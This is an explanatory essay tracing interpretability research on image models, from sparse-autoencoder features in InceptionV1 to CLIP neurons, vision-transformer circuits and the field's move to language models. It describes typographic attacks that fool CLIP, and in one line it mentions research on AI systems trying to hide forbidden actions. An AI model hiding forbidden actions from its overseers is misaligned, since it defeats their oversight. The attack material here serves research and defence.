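*Zoom In* had already defined a feature as a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons in a layer, and noted that combinations could be more useful than single neurons where these were polysemantic. Olah and colleagues sometimes searched for combinations with non-negative matrix factorization, which summarises a layer as a few groups of neurons that tend to be active together. They could use it to pick out the butterflies in a set of photographs. But this method produces fewer groups than the layer has neurons. If a layer uses superposition to represent more features than it has neurons, researchers need a method that can find more combinations than there are neurons.

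### Reading weights in a transformer

The first step in the curve work was to find out what individual neurons respond to. A transformer's residual stream offers no such starting point, because a matching change in the weights cancels out any rotation of the space. If x is the residual stream at some token, W a matrix that reads from it and R a rotation, then

(WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx

Each neuron in a CNN sets its own negative values to zero. Rotating the activation space before that step would change the result, so a network can benefit from aligning a feature with a single neuron. Neurons in a transformer's MLP layers also apply a function to each value separately, so Anthropic's researchers had reason to try to label what individual neurons represent, though they had little success in their 2021 paper.

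Attention heads were easier to read because their weight matrices are fixed, even though the connections between tokens change with the text. Elhage and colleagues studied models small enough that they could multiply these matrices together until the product's inputs and outputs were both words in the vocabulary. Olah had said in the 80,000 Hours interview that researchers often look at the weights in a vision model's first layer but almost never at later ones, because the first layer's inputs are simply red, green and blue. The vocabulary similarly helped his new team interpret the weights of the smallest transformers.

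Other parts of the method had no obvious counterpart in language models. A researcher can rotate a drawn curve one degree at a time, but there is no equally natural way to vary a sentence in small steps. Researchers also couldn't count on language models to have families of near-identical circuits that would reduce the work fiftyfold.

Some of this was technical failure. Naming neurons one at a time did not work for MLP layers, even though the team that tried it included the person who had done most to develop the approach. It failed mainly because neurons had several meanings, as they already did in InceptionV1. Reading weights still worked for attention heads once the researchers had adapted the method.

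### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition by giving every feature a place of its own. It takes the activations of one layer as a list of n numbers, x, and re-expresses them as a longer list of m feature activations, f. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, calculates how active each feature is. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from the features:

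f = max(0, W_e x + b_e)
x̂ = W_d f + b_d

W_e and W_d are matrices of weights, and b_e and b_d are constants. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, dᵢ, so the decoder describes the layer as a sum of directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is. The original network stays as it was. Only the autoencoder is trained, usually on a very large number of activations, to minimise

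L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each input from few features. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. In its newer training recipe, Anthropic multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction, |dᵢ|. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

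A layer with only two neurons shows why the penalty helps. Suppose the autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), each about 1 in length, and both neurons have an activation of 0.7. The third feature can reproduce this alone with an activation of 1, which adds 1 to the penalty. The first two can also reproduce it with activations of 0.7 each, but this adds 1.4. Training therefore favours using the third feature alone. If its direction represents cats, the autoencoder has a feature that activates for cats, although neither neuron responds only to cats.

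The formula doesn't guarantee that a person will recognise the features. An autoencoder may split one feature into several or leave two merged, and the result can change with λ and the number of features. Researchers still have to look at what activates each feature.

### Gorton's return to InceptionV1

Gorton, who worked at Cellware Labs, a small San Francisco company, trained autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1, which the Circuits group had catalogued. Each autoencoder had two to eight times as many features as its layer had neurons, depending on the layer. The training data were activations from ten positions in each photograph in ImageNet, the collection used to train InceptionV1, and each autoencoder processed about five billion activations in total.

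To save computation, Gorton sampled positions with strong activations more often, since most positions in a photograph, such as those in the background, activate the network only weakly. InceptionV1 divides its later layers into parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton used only one branch in each of the last two layers, also to save computation, including the 3b branch where the Circuits group had found curve detectors to be concentrated.

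Gorton used Lucent, a neglected software library, for feature visualization, but found that its copy of InceptionV1 handled one step, local response normalisation, slightly differently from the original. This changed the model's behaviour significantly, so Gorton had to correct it before the results were comparable with those of the Circuits group.

Some of the features explained neurons that the group had been unable to interpret. The uncategorised neuron 44 in the second layer contributed to several features, which respond to changes in brightness at different angles, to colour contrast, and to some fine patterns. A neuron in 3b had seemed to detect boundaries with fur on one side. The autoencoder separated it into a general boundary detector and one specifically for fur. Gorton checked features against photographs at ten levels of activation, from weak to strong. This was sensible because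 Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had found that examples from the extremes reveal little about how a neuron otherwise behaves.

Gorton repeated the group's test with drawn curves of many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known curve-detecting neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps where no neuron did. The responses of both neurons and features were measured in standard deviations on the same kind of drawing, which makes the comparison more convincing than two sets of pictures would be. Gorton reported that the features fill several gaps but did not give the total number of new detectors.

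Gorton also investigated one of the double curve detectors. The autoencoder broke it down mainly into three features, two for single curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature's maximum activation fell and those of the single-curve features rose. This supports the view that two features were sharing the neuron, but it also means that the breakdown depends partly on the penalty the researcher chooses.

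Gorton called the paper a very early report and did not try to show systematically that its examples were typical. The paper also covered only features. The group's strongest evidence in 2021 had been a working copy of a circuit, and Gorton didn't use the new features to build one.

### Later work on the same network

Gorton next studied mixed5b, a much later layer of InceptionV1, and then returned to symmetry. The Circuits group had found its families of rotated neurons by hand. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), Gorton trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder on rotated and mirrored versions of the same images to group related features in layer 3b automatically.

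*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) examined another subject from the Circuits thread, the tendency of similar features to collect in the same branch. It used autoencoders that keep only the k most active features and set the rest to zero, so they need no sparsity penalty. The paper reported examples of features spread across more than one layer. Its suggestions for further work included automated descriptions and a dashboard for viewing all the features at once, something like what Microscope once provided for InceptionV1's neurons.

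Other researchers continued to look for circuits in CNNs without using autoencoders. Andrade (2025) studied AlexNet, which is older than InceptionV1. The procedure scores each connection by how much it contributes to recognising a category, removes those with the lowest scores, and stops when accuracy falls to a chosen limit. The result is a smaller network for that category, which can be tested on new images. This method avoids having to name polysemantic neurons, but researchers still have to interpret the remaining connections to learn what they compute.

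The most interesting follow-up questions whether there were any separate curve detectors to miss. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that the neurons and the autoencoder features are both fragments of a single representation of orientation. In the simplest case, a network could represent the angle θ of a curve with two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, which give a point on a circle. A detector that prefers the angle φ could then use

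cos(θ − φ) = cos φ cos θ + sin φ sin θ

This is a weighted sum of the same two numbers for every φ. Ten or thirty detectors would all measure the same circle, so adding more would reveal nothing new about the network.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder can't represent a circle as one feature, because each of its features is a single direction. It covers the circle with many features, each active over a small range of angles. *Structuring Sparsity* shows mathematically that this is the expected result and calls it an artefact of the method. The paper's own method allows a feature to be a block of several directions. One such block stayed active for curves at every orientation and reconstructed the whole circle. The paper's method also found components that repeat every half turn, like cos 2θ, which explains why some families of curve neurons respond the same way to a curve and to its upside-down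 version.

If this is right, InceptionV1 already represented the orientations in the gaps, though not with dedicated neurons, and the number of detectors an autoencoder adds depends on the autoencoder. Gorton's main point still holds, because looking at neurons one at a time did hide part of what the layer represents. But the new curve features would then be a better description of the layer than the ten neurons were, rather than a set of parts that the network really contains.

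### A new tool or just a researcher

Gorton believed that the project had needed a new tool, and described polysemantic neurons as a roadblock for the original Circuits work and recent progress on autoencoders as an opportunity to return to it. Two groups published influential work with sparse autoencoders on language models in 2023. Gorton's paper followed in June 2024, using a training recipe that Anthropic had released earlier that year. Since Gorton took up InceptionV1 within about a year of the tool becoming available, the lack of a tool could explain much of the wait.

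The tool also took some effort to get right. Researchers who tried the same general approach on small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits found recognisable features, but couldn't tell whether these were real or just clusters of similar images. Accurate reconstruction required either about as many features as images or a great many features active at once. Given these results, a vision researcher who tried it in 2021 might reasonably have given up.

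But the basic idea was old and came from the study of vision. Gorton traces sparse autoencoders to dictionary learning and cites a 1997 paper by Bruno Olshausen and David Field on whether the brain's primary visual cortex uses a sparse code. Olshausen also co-wrote a paper applying dictionary learning to a transformer in late March 2021, about ten days before the last article in the Circuits thread. The Circuits group had already concluded that features could be combinations of neurons. Someone who stayed with InceptionV1 could have combined these ideas without waiting for work on language models.

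It is also unclear whether the curve work had to wait for a new tool. The ten neurons in 3b were among the cleanest in the network, and the promised comparison across models needed only a researcher and the methods available in 2020. The gaps between the detectors were already visible in the first article. The lack of a researcher explains the delay in this part of the project better than the lack of a tool does.

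The hiatus and the move to language models were probably both necessary for progress on the rest of InceptionV1. The group had no good way to deal with thousands of polysemantic neurons, and more years of the same work might have produced a longer catalogue with the same gaps. The people most likely to invent a better method were by then at Anthropic, and Olah and Carter, who had both written for the Circuits thread, helped write the company's 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders. They developed the method for a language model because that was what they were studying. One person at a small company could then apply it to InceptionV1 with a few adjustments. Gorton thanks Olah for discussions and feedback in both 2024 papers, so Olah was still willing to help with research on InceptionV1 after he had stopped working on it himself.

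## CLIP and vision transformers: who continued the work on newer image models

InceptionV1 dates from 2014, so the work on its curve detectors doesn't show whether the same tools work on current image models. Members of the Circuits group had tried them on a newer model, CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021. Goh and colleagues published their Distill article on CLIP's neurons two months later.

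CLIP consists of two networks. One converts an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training adjusts both so that an image's list resembles that of its own caption and differs from those of other captions. If u is the list for an image and v the list for a text, their similarity is

sim = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

To classify a photograph, a user writes one caption for each category, such as "An image of a Chihuahua", and picks the caption with the highest similarity to the photograph. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because new categories need no further training.

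### One neuron for a photograph, a drawing and a word

Petrov and Goh found the Spider-Man neuron while looking through the images that activate each neuron most. By comparison, a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects people responds to faces in photographs but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

CLIP's image network receives text only as pixels, so the team could render words as images and record which ones activated a neuron most. They combined this test with feature visualization and the photographs that activated each neuron most, and found neurons for emotions, seasons, art styles, famous people and regions of the world. Some of the regional neurons also respond to the right area of an unlabelled world map.

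In a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, the team judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 88%. The team also reused the hand-labelling method from the curve project to study a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, labelling about 650 images that activated it by different amounts. Over 90% of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump.

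The tools did not always work well. Feature visualization was difficult on the largest CLIP models, and the team didn't know why. It was also hard to show in a single picture that a neuron responds to faces, logos and words, so Goh developed a version of feature visualization that steers the picture towards a chosen theme. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *multimodal neurons*, reports that CLIP could often recognise a photograph taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, but that the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the model represented the city as a combination of neurons or in some more complicated form.

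### A paper label on an apple

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. When the team discovered that CLIP used text to classify images, Radford suggested trying to fool it with misleading words. One reason to expect this to work is that if a neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", later layers may treat the string as evidence of a piggy bank.

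In the best-known demonstration, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the researchers put a handwritten note reading "iPod" in the picture, as The Decoder reported. The behavior of CLIP's neurons gave reason to expect this kind of mistake, but not this particular word, which the researchers found by searching ImageNet's category names for short ones that worked as attacks. They found some other attacks by looking at neurons, including a neuron that responds to both waste containers and the words "trash" and "garbage".

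Goh and colleagues measured how often such attacks succeed by writing the same text in eight fixed places on each of 1,000 photographs. This changed about 7% to 8% of the pixels. An attack counted as successful only if the model ranked the intended wrong category first.

| Text added | Intended category | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
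| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The team found all of these except "shark" by looking at neurons. Neurons therefore helped the team think of attacks, but were a poor guide to how well each would work. The apple example also makes CLIP look more confused than it is, because better-worded captions greatly reduce such mistakes. CLIP can evidently represent both the fruit and the note, but it can't report both when it has to choose between "apple" and "iPod".

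### A leading model, but still a CNN

The team mainly studied a version of CLIP called RN50-x4. Its image network is an enlarged ResNet-50, a CNN design from 2015. OpenAI also trained versions of CLIP with a vision transformer, but the Distill article covers only CNNs. OpenAI wrote that many classical techniques for interpreting CNNs were "directly applicable to CLIP".

In early 2021 the group's tools still worked on a leading image model, and the group had just used them to find a weakness that mattered in practice. This is strong evidence that the group didn't leave vision because its tools were obsolete. It is much weaker evidence about whether the tools would have kept working, because image models were moving to transformers and feature visualization was already working less well on the largest CNN versions of CLIP.

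OpenAI released the weights of RN50-x4 and a second CNN version, added pictures of every neuron in RN50-x4 to Microscope, and invited outsiders to continue the research. Adding CLIP to Microscope had required moving the site's code to different software, which the article's contribution notes describe as technically difficult. In one follow-up, *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text Only Transformers*, Schwettmann (2023) looked for neurons similar to CLIP's in models that had learned only from text.

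### CLIP's attention heads in words

In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, studied the versions of CLIP that use a vision transformer. They followed Elhage and colleagues' work on language models and split the output into contributions from attention heads, rather than starting from neurons.

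Besides the tokens for image patches, a vision transformer has a class token, which ends up representing the whole image. Every layer adds something to the class token's residual stream. An attention head's addition is itself a sum over the patches it takes information from. The final representation is therefore

u = Σ c(l, h, i) + (contributions of the MLP layers) + (starting value)

where c(l, h, i) is what head h in layer l adds from patch i. (The full calculation also corrects for a step that rescales the activations.)

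To check which terms matter, the researchers first replaced the direct contributions of all the MLP layers with their averages over many images, which removed information about the particular picture. In a version called ViT-L, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Averaging the early attention layers also made little difference. Nearly all the direct effect came from the last four attention layers, which have 64 heads in total.

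Each head's contribution is in the same space as the lists of numbers CLIP produces for captions, so the researchers could compare it with text. They used ChatGPT to generate about 3,500 image descriptions. For each head, their program, TextSpan, picks the description whose direction captures the most variation in the head's output across images. It then removes that direction from the data and searches again, so that the next description captures variation the earlier ones missed. When the researchers kept only 60 descriptions per head and replaced everything else with its average, CLIP still reached 72.8% accuracy on ImageNet.

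Some heads specialised. The top descriptions for one were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". Others specialised in colours, textures, the number of objects or the photograph's location.

The researchers used these roles to correct a known error. Waterbirds is a test set that combines photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water, and classifiers often rely on the background. After the researchers averaged out the location heads, ViT-L's accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Some of this gain may have little to do with location, since removing ten random heads raised accuracy to 57.7% in the best of five attempts. In a larger model, ViT-H, removing the location heads raised accuracy only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

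Adding up the contributions by patch instead of by head shows which parts of a picture match a description. The researchers used this to separate objects from backgrounds and labelled 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best of six earlier methods.

Gandelsman and colleagues analysed only direct contributions, so their method doesn't detect an early layer's influence on later layers, which can be large. Many heads also had no clear role. Because the descriptions rely on CLIP's text network, the method can't be applied as it stands to a model that learned from images alone.

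### Tools from language models

Vision researchers got general-purpose software for looking inside transformers later than language researchers did. In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) blamed this for part of the gap between vision and language research. Their toolkit gives access to more than 75 image and video transformers and came with over 80 trained autoencoders. They kept TransformerLens's names and commands so that researchers could switch easily between language and vision. The team included researchers from Mila and McGill University in Montreal, Meta, the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

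Missing software was probably only one reason for the slower progress on vision transformers. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) attributes the slower progress to the models themselves. A language model works with distinct tokens, and each token can usually draw only on earlier ones. Image patches don't come from a fixed vocabulary, and each patch can typically draw on all the others, which makes it harder to tell where a meaningful step in the computation takes place.

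Joseph and colleagues also found that autoencoders needed many more active features for CLIP than for GPT-2 Small, a language model. Good autoencoders for GPT-2 Small use 12 to 74 active features per token, while those for CLIP needed more than 500 per image patch to reconstruct the activations about as well. When the researchers limited the number to 64 or 128, many features were still polysemantic.

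A patch may hold more information than a word. This version of CLIP divides a picture into about 50 patches, whereas GPT-2 handles up to 1,024 tokens. The total number of active features is therefore similar, at roughly 25,000 for a picture and between 12,000 and 76,000 for a full passage. Joseph and colleagues also suggested that training methods designed for language might not suit images.

Joseph and colleagues were also surprised that the model's error fell in some layers when they replaced CLIP's activations with an autoencoder's approximate reconstruction. They thought the autoencoder might be removing noise. The lower error also means that the reconstruction leaves out or changes something the original model used, so an explanation of the model with reconstructed activations isn't quite an explanation of the original.

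### Removing blue feathers

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025), Stevens, Chao and two colleagues, all at Ohio State University, used autoencoders to test explanations by changing features. They criticized feature visualization for offering no comparable test.

Their procedure converts an activation x into features, changes the activity of one feature from f to f′, and converts the result back. It also adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. If d is the feature's direction, the new activation works out as

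x′ = x + (f′ − f)d

so the change affects only that direction and leaves the autoencoder's errors out of the experiment.

In one example, CLIP classified a bird as a blue jay. The researchers selected the bird's wing and found a feature that responds to blue feathers. When they suppressed it, the classification changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. They also suppressed a feature for sand in DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta that learned from images without captions. A classifier that labels each part of a picture then changed "sand" to "earth, ground" or "water", while most of its other labels stayed the same.

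These interventions provide better evidence than a plausible label, because a feature that merely occurs alongside blue feathers shouldn't have this effect. But Stevens and colleagues relied mostly on individual examples they found by hand, and didn't report how often the interventions succeed.

Stevens and colleagues also compared CLIP with DINOv2. CLIP had a feature for Brazil that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. Stevens and colleagues concluded that models learn cultural concepts from captions. The regional neurons that Goh and colleagues found fit this idea, because they were in a CNN that had also learned from captions. The evidence from DINOv2 is weaker,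 since another autoencoder might have found a Brazil feature that this one missed.

Other researchers have applied the technique to models that do more than analyse images. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) used it on Stable Diffusion, which generates images, and on LLaVA, which combines an image model with a language model.

### What DINOv2 represents

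Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, made a much larger catalogue of DINOv2's features. Fel had earlier developed MACO, the improved method of feature visualization, but this study used a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features. The researchers trained it on 1.4 million images and allowed only eight active features per token. It still accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the activations, so not all vision transformers need the hundreds of active features that Joseph and colleagues needed for CLIP.

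The team looked at which features matter for different tasks and found that many classification categories relied on what they call "Elsewhere" features. One of these is active across a picture of a rabbit, except on the rabbit itself. It becomes inactive when the researchers remove the rabbit, so it isn't a background detector. Anyone who assumed that a feature describes the place where it is active would be misled by a heat map of this one into thinking that the model recognises rabbits by the grass around them.

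The most important features for separating objects followed outlines. Those for judging depth fell into three main families, which responded to converging lines, shadows and sudden changes in fine detail. In describing the last family, Fel and colleagues cite Schubert's Circuits thread article on high-low frequency detectors, so a finding from InceptionV1 was still useful for understanding a transformer.

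DINOv2 also has tokens called registers, which don't correspond to any patch. Hundreds of features were active only on registers and responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style. Only one feature was active exclusively on the class token.

Some results didn't fit the theory behind sparse autoencoders, which treats activations as sums of a few nearly independent directions. Many directions were more alike than the theory predicts, and some came in opposite pairs, such as one for white shirts and one for black. Three features were active across the whole set of images and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

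Fel and colleagues propose an alternative that follows from how attention works. For each token, an attention head calculates

output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … , where every α ≥ 0 and the α's add up to 1

This is a weighted average, so the output always lies between the v's. The model then adds the outputs of several heads. A token might therefore be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures, where each of these is a landmark in a bounded region. If that is right, a single direction is the wrong unit to look for, and adding more features to an autoencoder won't solve the problem. So far this is a hypothesis with some supporting evidence.

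### Typographic attacks again

Features describe what a model represents, but a circuit also includes connections. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany looked for circuits in vision transformers by adapting an algorithm made for language models.

The Vi-CD method compares a picture x with a copy x̃ from which an image-editing program has removed the object. It treats attention heads and MLP layers as points in a network and tests the connections between them one at a time. To test a connection, it replaces r(x), the signal one component passes to another, with r(x̃), which lacks the information about the object. If the score for the correct category hardly changes, the connection is unnecessary and the method leaves the replacement in place. The remaining connections form the circuit.

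In a standard vision transformer trained on ImageNet, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections recognised their category almost perfectly. Circuits found by the best of the faster methods needed about ten times as many connections to do as well.

The researchers also used this method on the weakness that Goh and colleagues had found in CLIP. They looked for the circuit that carries the influence of misleading text, then weakened the signal that the text adds to it. For large text, the success rate of attacks fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Weakening random circuits of the same size had no such effect. The defence against text around the edge of the picture reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures more, from 57.1% to 49.9%.

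This is a practical success, but these circuits are less informative than the car detector in InceptionV1. They show which components pass on the information about a revolver, but not whether it concerns the barrel or the grip. Żukowska and colleagues suggest combining their method with an analysis of neurons. When they repeated the search for the same category with different pictures, they got different circuits, though typically 60% to 80% of the connections found in either circuit were in both. They think the model has several ways of doing the same job, although the search's selection of connections may also be somewhat arbitrary. Testing every connection takes a lot of computation, so they haven't yet applied the method to the largest models.

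### Features that are hard to explain

A feature can be useful for changing a model's behaviour even if nobody can describe it well. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues tested how well a feature's description predicts when the feature is active. They worked at several German institutions, including Fraunhofer SIT, a computer security research institute, and the Berlin University of Applied Sciences.

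They divided each picture into 16 parts and used one model to caption each part. They gave a language model the captions and activations from five pictures that strongly activated a feature, and it wrote a description of the feature. It then used this description to predict the activations in ten other pictures, five that strongly activated the feature and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so a perfect description would score 1.

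The researchers tried 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and data. Every autoencoder reconstructed the activations well, accounting for 89% to 99% of their variation. But the average score for the descriptions ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Other common measures of interpretability were mostly inconsistent with this score and with one another, so a researcher could make an autoencoder look good or bad by choosing the measure.

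The features may be meaningful despite their low scores. Captions leave out much of what is in a picture, and Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that any of the models involved could have caused the low scores. They also cite a score of about 0.15 from a similar test on a language model, so there is little sign that autoencoders do worse on images. Scores from 16 human participants agreed moderately with the automatic ones, but this comparison covered only two features, one for branches and one for water.

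### The people involved

None of the nine Circuits authors worked with Gandelsman, Joseph, Stevens, Fel, Żukowska or Chiaburu on these studies of vision transformers. Goh, who had led the study of CLIP's neurons, turned to language models. Goh and Cammarata co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 paper on using language models to explain neurons in language models, and Goh and Radford co-wrote the company's 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders.

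People who had studied CLIP's neurons helped develop both methods on language models, and other researchers then applied them to images. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted their score from the 2023 paper, and Joseph and colleagues included the 2024 paper's type of autoencoder in Prisma.

A few researchers worked on both language and vision models. Steinhardt co-wrote a well-known study of a circuit in GPT-2 before working on CLIP's attention heads. Lee Sharkey, a co-author of Prisma, co-wrote one of the 2023 papers that made sparse autoencoders popular for language models. Joseph developed an earlier framework for vision transformers with Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens.

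The clearest personal link to Distill is Wattenberg, who worked with Fel on DINOv2 but had not written for the Circuits thread. Joseph was also on that team, and Lorenz Hufe, who co-wrote Prisma with Joseph, later led the work on Dyslexify, a separate defence against typographic attacks. These overlaps suggest that a new community is forming, with its own software and recurring collaborators. In October 2026, *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* described the mechanistic interpretability of vision transformers as "still emerging".

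## How far the field's attention moved, and what moved it

In 2026, research on the inner workings of vision transformers was still a small subject, while hundreds of people were studying those of language models. Attention had clearly moved toward language models, but the size of the shift is hard to measure because estimates of how many people work in the field don't separate work on images from work on text.

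### Counting papers and people

Citations in papers from the 2020 meeting of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, give some idea of where the field's attention started. Naomi Saphra found that more than three times as many of these papers cited CVPR, a major computer vision conference, as cited any of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences, where many language researchers publish. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that machine learning researchers then regarded results on images as central and language as an application.

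But the count covers all of machine learning, and interpretability is a small part of it. A paper can also cite a vision conference without being about images, and a count for a single year can't show a change.

Estimates of the number of researchers are rougher still. Olah said in 2020 that about ten people were working on circuits projects. Wiblin wrote in his introduction to a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Reverse engineering*, a page from an online survey of AI safety research, gives a single estimate for all types of model, equivalent to 100 to 200 full-time researchers. It covers a broader group than Olah's ten, since it names Yonatan Belinkov, who comes from an older tradition of language research.

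The figures are rough, but the field can't have changed mainly because vision researchers switched to language. Even if all ten people Olah mentioned had switched, they would have made up at most a tenth of the later field. Most of the others must have started with language models or come from other kinds of research.

The number of people working on vision may not have fallen, even if vision's share of the field did. If one in twenty of the 100 to 200 researchers worked on image models, that would be five to ten people, about as many as in 2020.

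Counting conference papers on each type of model before and after 2021 would miss much of the early work on language, so the move to language would look later and smaller than it was. Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newer interpretability researchers mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI safety argued against publishing because they thought the results could help others build dangerous systems.

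Workshops and grants show that the field grew, but not which models it studied. The organisers of a 2024 ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability defined the subject as reverse engineering the algorithms in neural networks, a definition that includes image classifiers. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, have given millions of dollars in grants for this research. Their paper doesn't divide the total between vision and language.

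### The division between two research communities

Any count also depends on how one defines mechanistic interpretability. Some people use the term only for research that shows how a network's internal parts cause its behaviour, and others use it for any study of those parts. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that it can also mean any research a particular community produces, or all interpretability research. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the people associated with Distill's Circuits thread and Anthropic's Transformer Circuits thread as an example of such a community.

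The labels can be hard to apply even to one experiment. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation from one run of a model with the activation from another run and observes how the output changes. In a popular 2022 guide, Nanda classified this technique as mechanistic interpretability and credited it to a paper called ROME, but classified ROME itself as something else. Two other groups had already used the technique on neural networks in 2020.

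If "the field" means a particular community, vision research nearly disappeared from it after 2021, but the same kind of research continued elsewhere. Ghiasi, Fel, Geirhos, Zimmermann and their colleagues all published studies of the internals of image networks in 2022 or 2023, and none of them had written for the Circuits thread. Their work is a good reason not to say that researchers in general gave up on vision.

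But most of these studies tested or improved feature visualization and didn't trace circuits through the weights. Few people were trying to explain an entire image network neuron by neuron to begin with, and that effort did lapse when they turned to other things.

Interpretability researchers were studying language models well before 2021. By 2016 they were publishing detailed studies of linguistic structure in neural networks. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular at any ACL conference, and in 2020 ACL gave interpretability its own track. The shift towards language looks smaller when this research is counted than when the history starts with Anthropic's first paper, as it often does in popular tutorials.

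Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classifier's answer. Saliency methods were the dominant way of explaining image models at the time. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider Olah's approach novel in computer vision, but in language research it continued years of existing work on neurons, attention heads and internal representations. Earlier researchers had described individual attention heads with predictable behaviour, and Anthropic's team went further by explaining how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated pattern. But the newcomers often didn't know the older literature, and the researchers who had written it complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing old methods. Belinkov wrote that one paper had ignored about five years of relevant work.

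Saphra and Wiegreffe say the newcomers arrived after GPT-3, when many researchers changed subjects. The Circuits authors did not move to Anthropic together, although this account makes it sound as if they did. Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning altogether. They had often joined because of arguments that language models might threaten human survival. One common route was MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that began in 2021.

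By 2024 many of the established language researchers were calling their work mechanistic too. In August 2025, Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and Anthropic brought academic and industry researchers together to discuss the next five years. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a paper for that meeting, Potts (2025) called it an awkward time for the field, which was making rapid technical progress but facing a good deal of scepticism or outright dismissal from others.

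### Nanda's case for language models

Around the beginning of 2023, Nanda argued for studying language models in a list of about 200 open problems for newcomers. He admired the work on image models and wrote that it had helped convince him that reverse engineering a neural network was possible. But very few people had done such work, and by then most of the field was studying large language models.

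Nanda wanted to understand AI systems with human-level abilities well enough to help align them, that is, to make them act as people intend. He thought language models were far more likely than image models to be a central part of such systems, although he expected the systems to handle images too. So he concluded that, other things being equal, additional effort should go to language.

Nanda still saw reasons for some researchers to work on images. He wrote that some insights carry over between kinds of models and that it is hard to predict which architecture will matter most. He wanted the field's research to be varied, and thought people often do their best work on whatever fascinates them. His list included 18 numbered problems on image models, such as applying the circuits methods to vision transformers and hand-coding curve detectors that also handle colour. These made up about a tenth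 of the list, which is probably more than the share of researchers working on vision at the time.

His prediction about language models has held up well. Anthropic's researchers now investigate safety problems such as AI systems attacking real computer systems and trying to hide forbidden actions, neither of which an image classifier can do. But the conclusion also depends on how many people already work on each subject. If nearly everyone studies language models, one more person may add less there than in a neglected area. In Gorton's first paper on InceptionV1, for example, a single researcher used a borrowed method to find curve features that a team had missed.

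Someone with a different goal could also accept Nanda's prediction but reject his advice. A scientist who wants to know whether different networks learn the same circuits needs to study several kinds of network, and image models are useful because their inputs can be varied smoothly. Nanda was enthusiastic about vision research on general questions like this.

One of those questions was how much effort researchers would waste if the field moved to a new architecture. The switch from CNNs to transformers is a partial test. Feature visualization did not work on text without major changes, and the catalogue of InceptionV1's neurons was of no direct use. But researchers kept the idea of a circuit and the practice of checking an explanation by intervening in the network. A few years earlier, when transformers replaced networks that read text one word at a time, language researchers likewise continued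 to study neurons and to test what a model's activations reveal about grammar. Methods and questions therefore seem to carry over to a new architecture better than findings about particular models.

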